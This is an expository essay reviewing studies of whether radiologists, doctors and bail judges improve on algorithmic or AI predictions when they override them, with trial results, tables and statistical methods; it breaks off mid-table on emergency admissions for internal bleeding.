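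The AI's lead over the radiologists depends on the standard as well. Against a standard built from other participants, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists when those participants had the history and 48% when they didn't. Combining the AI with a radiologist's reading raised these figures to 63% and 65%. In the clear cases, the AI beat 61% of the radiologists and the combination beat 62%. The radiologists therefore seem to have added most where experts could reasonably disagree, which is also where the panel is the least reliable guide to the truth.

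A better test would use an outcome that doesn't depend on a radiologist's opinion, but such outcomes are hard to get for many chest findings. Doctors can confirm an enlarged heart only by imaging, surgery or autopsy, and they tend to order further tests only for patients who already look ill.

Even if the history helps radiologists detect disease, that advantage over AI needn't be permanent. Agarwal and colleagues explain that developers seldom train AI on patient histories because someone has to review the text by hand to protect patients' privacy. An AI with access to the notes, vital signs and laboratory results could use them too.

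### Dividing the cases

If radiologists are bad at combining the AI's advice with their own reading, a hospital could stop asking them to do so. Agarwal and colleagues propose using the AI's probability to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output, or a radiologist who does. They assumed that a human reading costs $10 and looked for the assignment of cases that minimises the combined cost of mistakes and radiologists' time.

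When the AI was confident that airspace opacity was absent, its output helped radiologists, but they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and seeing its output made them worse. They didn't work faster with it either. So the best division of cases rarely used a radiologist with AI assistance. If a missed case of airspace opacity costs less than $100, the AI should handle almost all cases. If it costs much more, radiologists should handle about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output.

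A perfect updater would usually work with the AI when mistakes are expensive. But even if a missed case cost $10,000, the AI would still handle 21% of cases alone. In those cases, even a perfect updater would only confirm the AI's decision, so a radiologist's reading would not be worth paying for.

The calculation covers one finding at a time. A chest X-ray may show a dozen, and if the AI is unsure about any of them, a radiologist has to open the image anyway. That would reduce the time saved, though the hospital could still use the AI's answer for the findings where it is more reliable. Radiologists may also change how they read once they realise they receive only the cases the AI found difficult.

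Hiding the AI's output may not be necessary. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that the AI should decide the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. In their setting, however, the best policy showed people the AI's prediction, though this added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. They attribute people's weak response to the AI more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI.

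In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested two other remedies, training people to combine probabilities better and training the AI to concentrate on information that people aren't already using. A radiologist who treated the second kind of AI's reading as independent of their own would be roughly right. That AI might help radiologists more even if it were less accurate on its own.

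In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a broader proposal. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), describes three arrangements. In the first, the AI could prepare the clinical context before the radiologist interprets the image. In the second, the radiologist could interpret the image first and the AI could then write the report. In the third, the hospital could divide the cases, with the AI clearing normal X-rays, radiologists handling others alone and the two sharing the rest.

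The experiment supports only the division of cases, since it didn't test the other two arrangements. It also doesn't show that an AI could safely clear normal X-rays. Researchers would first need to know how often it misses something serious among the cases it is most confident about. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and what happens to patients. Such a pilot would need to send a random sample of the cleared X-rays to radiologists. Otherwise the hospital would have no human readings of them and couldn't tell whether its radiologists would have caught the AI's mistakes.

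## Doctors given a chatbot's diagnosis of written cases

In the radiology experiment, some doctors read a patient history that the AI never received. Most trials of doctors with chatbots remove that difference by giving both the same written summary of a case. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of this kind, in which 50 American doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six cases. All the doctors could use their ordinary reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, through ChatGPT. The median score per case was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

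The trial ran in late 2023 and used GPT-4, which is long out of date, but later researchers reused the cases and scoring. The cases described real patients and came from a collection that researchers had used in the 1990s to test diagnostic software. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each case gave the patient's history, physical examination findings and some test results.

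For each case, the doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two assessors marked each answer without knowing which group it came from. Of the 19 points, 15 were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against them, and only 4 were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A chatbot fills in the grid thoroughly every time, while a doctor with about nine minutes per case may leave out a finding she noticed. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from fuller answers rather than better diagnoses.

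### Why doctors didn't use the better answer

The researchers got the 92% by running a prompt they had refined in advance on the full text of each case. The doctors had an empty chat box and no training in how to use it. A doctor who pasted in the whole case and asked for a completed grid would have seen much the same answer as the researchers did, but one who asked only for the causes of a low platelet count would have seen a general list. The second doctor never saw the better answer, so her lower score isn't evidence of a failed override.

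Other doctors may have seen the right answer and rejected it. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may ask the chatbot only about it, or dismiss a suggestion that contradicts her first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that Goh and colleagues didn't measure why the doctors failed to benefit, so these explanations remain hypotheses. All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had consulted the chatbot, so outright refusal to use it isn't the reason.

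Doctors sometimes benefit from a chatbot's help. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier trial on deciding what to do next for a patient. The median score was 41% for doctors with GPT-4, close to the 42% for GPT-4 alone and above the 34% for doctors with ordinary resources.

### What a written case leaves out

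When the doctor and the model read the same text, the doctor has no extra contextual information, which removes one way she could improve on the AI's diagnosis. She can still improve on it if the AI misreads the text or lacks medical knowledge that she has, so the trial tests something like the semi-strong form of efficiency.

A doctor seeing a man with a headache might notice that he answers questions slowly, and his wife might tell her that he is never like this. In a trial with written cases, the doctor would know this only if the summary mentioned it, and then the AI would have it too. A failed override in such a trial shows that the doctor used the AI's answer badly, and perhaps that she can add little to the AI's reading of a finished summary, but it doesn't show what she would have known at the bedside.

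The score for "GPT-4 alone" also depended on the work of other doctors, who had interviewed and examined each patient, chosen the tests and decided which facts belonged in the summary. One case described a purple, red, lacy rash, and GPT-4 could use that clue only because somebody had looked at the patient's skin. In Sawyer's terms, the trial compared ways of combining facts after people had gathered them. Goh and colleagues make a similar point and warn against taking their result as a reason to let a chatbot diagnose patients without a doctor.

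### Doctor first or AI first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring to test whether a better procedure would help. They wrote instructions that made GPT-4 analyse each case, compare its view with the doctor's and comment on the differences. Of the 70 doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could revise their answers after reading its response.

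Both procedures raised doctors' average score, from 75% without AI to 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they saw it second. The AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, although doctors who saw the AI's answer first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

When the doctors who had first answered alone then used the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 (8%) and stayed the same in 83.

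The doctor's answer also influenced the AI when the AI went second, even though the AI had been instructed to ignore it when forming its own view. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had read her answer and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as independent support is then partly counting her own opinion twice, which is a new form of signal dependence neglect. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI record its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's.

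### Training the doctors

If doctors waste good advice because they don't know how to use a chatbot, training should help. A team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist in Lahore, ran a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training, including practice in recognising the AI's mistakes. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the results for the 58 who finished. Those with GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 71% on average, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who were using it:

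| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Trained doctors in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |

The gain in Pakistan was far larger than in the American trials, but this doesn't show that training caused the difference. Every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Doctors who score 43% alone also have much more room to improve with an AI than doctors who score 75%.

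Doctors with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of these comparisons. Better procedures seem to have brought them closer to its score, but they could achieve that just by deferring to it more. Doctors in the Pakistani trial may still have had something to add. According to LUMS, Qazi's university, doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi said that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. If those facts were in the written cases, the AI had the information but misread it. But the doctors may have won some of these cases by luck, so the researchers would still need to test whether warning signs in the text predict when doctors will outperform the AI.

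### Advice that was deliberately wrong

Doctors can also lose accuracy by trusting an AI too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised test of this in the summer of 2025. The 44 participants, also in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each could consult GPT-4o's suggestions on six written cases. Half received them unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

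The doctors given the unaltered suggestions scored 85% on average, and those given the flawed ones scored 73%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8 to 20). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered suggestions and 76.1% with the flawed ones, a difference of 18 points after adjustment.

These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound. If the errors did harm only in the other three, the adjusted loss there was about twice as large, at 28 points on the main score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis. Even then, the doctors would have put the right diagnosis first in more than half of the cases with flawed advice. Some may not have read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT.

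The experiment had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine two effects that it can't separate. Wrong advice may have misled doctors who would have got the case right alone, which is automation bias. Doctors given wrong advice also went without the help that correct advice would have given.

Automation bias makes it harder to tell what doctors know. If a doctor would have caught an error working alone but accepts it after seeing the AI's answer, she counts as agreeing with the AI in an override study. Her overrides then understate what she could have contributed. Researchers can avoid this by recording her diagnosis before she sees the AI's answer, as Everett and colleagues did in one of their two groups.

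### Clinics where the doctor has met the patient

In a working clinic, the doctor usually knows things that nobody has typed into a computer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) used a setting closer to a real clinic than written cases are. The AI made suggestions during simulated consultations, while doctors were still asking questions, and the researchers again saw signs of overreliance.

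*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The trial had 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. About half of the officers had an AI system that read their notes as they typed and showed a red alert when it classified something in them as wrong or harmful. The officer could see and question the patient, while the AI had only the notes.

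Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the system may have had a modest benefit or none. But expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly in the AI group.

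The researchers also examined 1,000 red alerts. Expert reviewers judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. At least 484 of the other 716 responses must have come from officers who followed some or all of the advice, so rejection of the AI's advice wasn't the only problem.

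Much of this is probably strong evidence that the officers handled the advice badly, but the reviewers hadn't met the patients either. An officer may have ignored a recommended drug because the patient had already tried it or couldn't afford it. If she didn't write this down, her decision would look unjustified to anyone reading the notes. A clinic could check for such cases by asking officers to type a reason whenever they reject an alert, then running the AI again with that reason included.

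The trial can't show whether the officers improved on the AI, because it had no group of patients whose treatment the AI alone decided. It compared officers who had the AI with officers who didn't, which is the comparison a clinic manager cares about most.

### Stronger models

Later models have increased the AI's lead on written cases. Brodeur and colleagues gave Goh's six cases to OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored a median of 97%. With only six cases, this wasn't a statistically significant improvement on GPT-4's 92%. On the cases about what to do next for a patient, the improvement was much clearer, from 42% to 86%.

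They also compared a later version, o1, with two experienced doctors on 79 real emergency cases at a Boston hospital. o1 and the doctors each gave a second opinion at three stages of the patient's visit. When patients first arrived, o1 named the correct diagnosis or something very close in 66% of cases, while the doctors did so in 54% and 48%. By the time the hospital admitted them, the figures were 80% for o1 and 76% and 68% for the doctors, so o1's lead over the better doctor shrank as more information came in. The final version of the study covers 76 cases and reports a similar lead on arrival, according to a 2026 summary by epocrates, a medical reference service.

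These cases were real, but the doctors and the AI still worked only from text. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) that the AI would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

The lead can be very large on harder cases. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine doctors on 302 of them. OpenAI has since replaced o3 too. Models may still have weaknesses that such scores don't show. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities to consider before reaching it.

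### Combining the two lists

A doctor who scores below an AI may still improve on the AI's accuracy if a good rule is used to combine their answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors. They used 40,762 answers from doctors, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list, and gave the same text to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The doctors hadn't seen the models' answers.

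Their rule gives a diagnosis a full point if it is first on a list, half a point if it is second, a third of a point if it is third, and so on. It then multiplies the points by a weight for the accuracy of whoever made the list. Here is an invented case in which the AI has a weight of 1.2 and the doctor a weight of 1:

| Diagnosis | AI's rank | Doctor's rank | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
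| Pulmonary embolism | 1 | not listed | 1.2 |
| Pneumonia | 2 | not listed | 0.6 |
| Tuberculosis | 3 | 1 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| Asthma | not listed | 2 | 0.5 |

Tuberculosis comes first because the AI had also listed it. If the AI had left it out, tuberculosis would have scored only 1 and the AI's first choice would have stayed on top. When people and models make different mistakes, combining their answers this way works well because they are more likely to agree on the right disease than on any one of the thousands of wrong ones.

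Adding a single doctor's list improved all five models, although most of them were more accurate than the average doctor. The best model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five in 34% of cases, and a doctor had listed it in about 30% of those. Someone who always chose the right answer when either the doctor or the model had it would therefore have reached about 76% accuracy (the oracle ceiling), compared with 66% for the model alone. Combining the lists achieved part of that gain.

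So these models were not efficient relative to an institution that had both lists, even though the doctors had no extra facts about the patients. Zöller and colleagues caution that the platform's editors may favour instructive cases over common ones, and that the gain in practice would probably be smaller. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions* describes another study, by Lam and colleagues (2025), in which pooled input from doctors also improved AI models' rankings of diagnoses.

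The five models in Zöller's study date from 2024 or earlier, and the best of them gained least from a doctor's help. o3's first choice was right in 60% of cases and the internists' in 15.9%. If they were right independently of each other, at least one would be right in about 66% of cases, which is the oracle ceiling. The real ceiling is probably lower, since cases the AI gets wrong tend to be hard for doctors too. A rule that combined their answers would achieve only part of the six-point gain over o3 alone, and a stronger model would leave less room for improvement.

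## Judges who override pretrial risk scores

The trials with doctors reported averages over many doctors who each answered a handful of cases, which can't show whether a few of them could reliably improve on the AI. Bail courts offer better evidence because one judge may decide hundreds of cases with an algorithm's score in front of her.

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In many places, she first sees a pretrial risk score, which estimates the chance that the defendant, if released, will miss a court date or be arrested again. The score may come with a recommendation, which she is free to ignore. An override is lenient if she releases someone against the recommendation and harsh if she detains someone against it.

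### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a planner changes a sales forecast, the company still learns how much it sold. But when a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have come back if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives this difficulty its name. Because judges' decisions determine which outcomes are observed, the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample of everyone arrested.

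This hides the results of harsh overrides in particular. If a judge jailed 20 people who would all have turned up for trial, her mistakes would not appear in the records.

Random assignment helps with this problem. Cases usually go to whichever judge is on duty, so over time strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* to compare New York City judges with an algorithm. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the ten the algorithm rates riskiest. That leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released, so the researchers can compare the two groups without guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

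Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more of their defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing the same number of defendants, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%.

These judges hadn't seen the algorithm's predictions, so they weren't overriding it. But Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model of the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. Releasing defendants in the order this model predicted led to better results than the judges' real decisions. So whatever else the judges noticed, such as a defendant's manner or clothes, seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

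### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who did see a score. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system that used facts such as age, earlier arrests and whether the defendant was on probation. It recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

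For each defendant, the judge received a report with the scores and some facts that the algorithm didn't use, including the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and any warnings from a court officer, for example about mental illness. The judge usually decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video link and took less than five minutes. Judges had some context, but much less than a doctor has at the bedside.

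A judge who releases fewer people than the algorithm recommends may be stricter without disagreeing with it about anyone's risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have misbehaved if the court had released them instead.

A rough comparison shows why most judges did worse than the algorithm. Together, the judges released 3,142 defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and 29% of these missed court or were arrested again. They detained 3,784 whom it recommended releasing. Releasing the first group instead of the second made sense only if more than 29% of the second group would have missed court or been arrested again.

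The researchers again used the near-random assignment of judges, this time to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. They plotted each judge's misconduct rate among released defendants against her release rate, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. For defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, this gave an estimated average misconduct rate of 13.8%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. If the detained members of that group had been as risky as the people released in their place, the average would have been about 16%.

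At the same release rates, defendants' misconduct rates were on average 2.4 points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and about 10% did better. The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same shares.

The study also includes a more startling result, that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing people at random. This is much less secure, as the estimates under other assumptions show:

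| Analysis in Angelova and colleagues | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time of hearing | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Misconduct weighted by its social cost | 91% | 80% |

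If a judge knew nothing about defendants and released them at random, those released would on average be as risky as defendants overall. To do worse, she would have to favour riskier defendants, which ignorance alone can't explain. The main analysis puts the average risk at 14.7% for all defendants and 15.9% for those released. These figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have misbehaved if released. That seems low, because the algorithm had flagged about two in five of them as high risk, and 29% of the flagged defendants whom judges released did misbehave. The 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, and a small error in it would considerably change the comparison with random release.

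### Luck and skill

Some of the judges who beat the algorithm may have been lucky. The average judge in the study decided about 610 cases and released about 500 people. At a misconduct rate of 16%, chance would typically move her measured rate by about 1.6 percentage points. If every judge were truly 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, about 7% of the 62, or four judges, would still appear to beat it. A judge with only 100 cases would appear to beat it more than a quarter of the time.

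To correct for this, Angelova and colleagues treated each judge's measured gap from the algorithm as her true gap plus an error of known size, and assumed that the true gaps follow a bell curve. They estimated that 10% of judges were truly better than the algorithm, considerably fewer than had appeared to be before the correction. A bell curve wide enough to fit large differences between judges will always put a few of them ahead of the algorithm, but a method that doesn't assume this shape gave a similar estimate of 8%. The standard error of the 10% estimate is about six points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%.

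The researchers also split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, a judge whose earlier record predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's was on average 0.69 points above it later. After allowing for noise, the correlation between predicted and later performance was 0.64. So the differences between judges largely persist. But they can persist even if every judge does worse than the algorithm. A stricter test would select the judges who beat the algorithm in the first half and check whether they beat it again in the second.

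A court would have trouble finding the better judges without such records. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor didn't predict which judges were better. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among them, but the researchers tested eight characteristics, which gives about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant by luck. When they considered all the characteristics together, this result was no longer significant. A judge's confidence might help identify good overrides, as the estate agent's did, but a court would have to start recording it.

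How often a judge overrode the algorithm didn't predict her skill either. Hiring managers seem to be different. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. The study judged hires by how long they stayed (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, 2016).

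A firm could act on that pattern by limiting exceptions, but a limit on overrides in the bail court would restrict good and bad judges alike. Still, the hiring result doesn't show that the managers knew nothing useful. A manager who makes two exceptions a year and one who makes 20 may each have good reasons for two of them. Hoffman and colleagues conclude only that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes, and they don't rule out that managers have some useful private information.

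### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided judges into two groups, calling a judge high-skill if the estimated probability that she was worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This generous definition includes a judge who is 80% likely to be worse. The high-skill group handled about a fifth of the cases. At the same release rates, its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points higher. Luck probably exaggerates both figures, because the study used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure them.

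The two groups used the algorithm's own inputs in almost the same way. Both released fewer people as the score rose, for example, and both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest. They differed more in how they used the rest of the report. The figures below show how much each fact changed the chance of release, in percentage points, for defendants who were otherwise similar on paper:

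| Fact in the report | High-skill judges | Low-skill judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| Address in another state | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| Violent charge involving an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Warning noted by the court officer | −0.5 | +2.3 |

The low-skill judges reacted too strongly to the first two facts, which did not predict misconduct particularly well, and too weakly to the last two, which did predict it.

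Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After a low-skill judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, her release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over her next four shifts, and their misconduct rate didn't detectably improve. High-skill judges showed no such reaction, although the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance.

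In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race. The researchers conclude that the better judges made good use of private information, while the others mostly added noise.

Models of each group's decisions support this conclusion. The researchers modeled the high-skill and low-skill judges separately, using only the algorithm's inputs. Both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, but the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, as did most of Goldberg's psychologists. Greater consistency would therefore have brought the low-skill judges close to the algorithm's accuracy, but not past it.

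The high-skill judges' knowledge is harder to identify. Facts from the report explained almost none of the group's 1.5-point advantage when the researchers added them to the models, even though the judges had made most of their decisions from that report. The judges may have combined its facts in ways that a model of the whole group can't capture, or noticed details that the researchers didn't code. Some of the advantage may also be luck.

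Alternatively, the high-skill judges may have changed what defendants did. They were 9 points more likely than low-skill judges to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to require supervision, while low-skill judges more often demanded money bail. If supervision makes people turn up for trial, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she predicts no better than the score. The court would still benefit from her decisions, but they wouldn't be evidence that she could foresee the algorithm's errors.

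If the better judges' advantage is real, it doesn't show in the average result of 2.4 points. A court that looked only at the average would make every judge follow the algorithm. If the court let the high-skill group keep its overrides, the misconduct rate would, at face value, fall by about another 0.3 points, because a 1.5-point gain would apply to a fifth of the cases. This is small compared with the gain from stopping the other judges' overrides, and a better algorithm might shrink it further. When the researchers replaced the points system with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, the share of judges who did better than the algorithm fell from 10% to 5%.

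### Overrides made for other reasons

A judge may agree with the algorithm that a defendant has a 35% chance of missing court and release him anyway because he looks after a sick parent. A study that counts only misconduct would record her decision as a prediction error, even though her prediction matched the algorithm's. Comparing judges at the same release rate adjusts for overall leniency but not for extra leniency towards carers.

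Both research teams chose to study bail because the law allows judges few aims there. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct, and New York law tells judges to consider only whether the defendant will come back to court. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against drawing similar conclusions about sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. An algorithm that predicts reoffending better than a judge does wouldn't necessarily choose better sentences.

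Judges don't always keep to the aims the law gives them, so Angelova and colleagues tested for other aims. If the low-skill judges had cared mainly about serious crime, they should have done better when misconduct was weighted by its social cost, but 91% of all judges still did worse than the algorithm. If they had favoured some group of defendants, they should have done better in comparisons within that group, but at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group the researchers examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. The low-skill judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, since more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial disparities. These checks make different values an unlikely explanation for most of the 90%, though they can't rule out sympathies that depend on unrecorded facts.

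Elections give clearer evidence that judges have another aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and that they went back to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges presumably did not change their minds for a few weeks about who was dangerous. They may have feared the headlines if someone they had released against a recommendation committed a crime. The workers in Weitzner's model also protect their reputations, but they do it by overriding an algorithm.

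A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and didn't receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a bad outcome if the algorithm recommended the same thing. How often they override it would then depend partly on who gets the blame. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) likewise describes judges using the scores in light of bureaucratic, legal and political pressures.

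Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out when researchers can tell a mistaken prediction from an unusual preference. Roughly, they need some fact about defendants that should matter to a judge only because it predicts misconduct. If no preference or plausible private information could justify how she treats that fact, she must be misjudging the risk. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his estimate that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic prediction mistakes. This is compatible with the 90% from the other city, because the 20% is a minimum for judges whose choices only a mistake can explain, while the 90% includes every judge who did worse than the algorithm at the task the law set, whatever her reasons.

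## Emergency doctors and a test for knowledge the algorithm lacks

The better bail judges seemed to know things the algorithm didn't, but the researchers had to infer this from how well those judges did overall. A more direct test is to compare people whose inputs to the algorithm are identical. Suppose two patients arrive at an emergency department with the same blood pressure, blood results and answers to every other question on a form. Any algorithm that uses only the form must make the same prediction for both. If doctors admit one and send the other home, and across many such pairs the admitted patient is usually the one who turns out to need treatment, the doctors are probably using something that isn't on the form.

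Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. Let X be everything the algorithm can see, Ŷ the expert's judgement and Y the outcome. The test starts from the assumption that

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that among people with the same X, the expert's judgement has no relationship with the outcome. If the data contradict this, she has information that no algorithm limited to X could supply, however sophisticated it is.

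An expert can pass the test even if she is much less accurate than the algorithm. Alur and colleagues give the example of an outcome that is the sum of a recorded factor and an unrecorded one, plus noise. The expert notices only whether each factor is positive or negative. An algorithm that measures the recorded factor precisely can easily beat her, even after the best possible rescaling of her answers, but only she knows anything about the unrecorded factor.

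### Swapping the judgements

To run the test, researchers pair up cases whose recorded data are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair, they toss a coin and, if it lands heads, swap the expert's two judgements but not the outcomes. They repeat this for all the pairs, perhaps 1,000 times, and count how many of the shuffled versions contain no more mistakes than the real one. If the expert knew nothing beyond the recorded data, a swap would be as likely to remove mistakes as to add them, so her real record should contain about as many mistakes as a typical shuffled version.

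Here is an invented example with six pairs of patients. A mistake is an unnecessary admission or sending home someone who needed care:

| Pair | Doctors admitted | Needed care | Mistakes now | Mistakes after a swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First patient | First patient | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | First patient | First patient | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Second patient | Second patient | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Both | First patient | 1 | 1 |
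| 5 | First patient | Neither | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Second patient | First patient | 2 | 0 |

Only four pairs matter, because swapping makes no difference when the doctors treated both patients alike or when both had the same outcome. The doctors got three of those four right. Coin tosses would do at least as well 5 times in 16, so this is no evidence that the doctors knew anything extra. If they had got 30 out of 40 right, coin tosses would match or beat them only about once in 900 tries.

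### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Emergency doctors decide which of these patients to admit, and the standard algorithm for that decision is the Glasgow-Blatchford score. It runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts: two blood measurements, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease or black stools, or has fainted during this illness. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

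The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple rules based on the score:

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share of bad outcomes caught | Share of other patients sent home |
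| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

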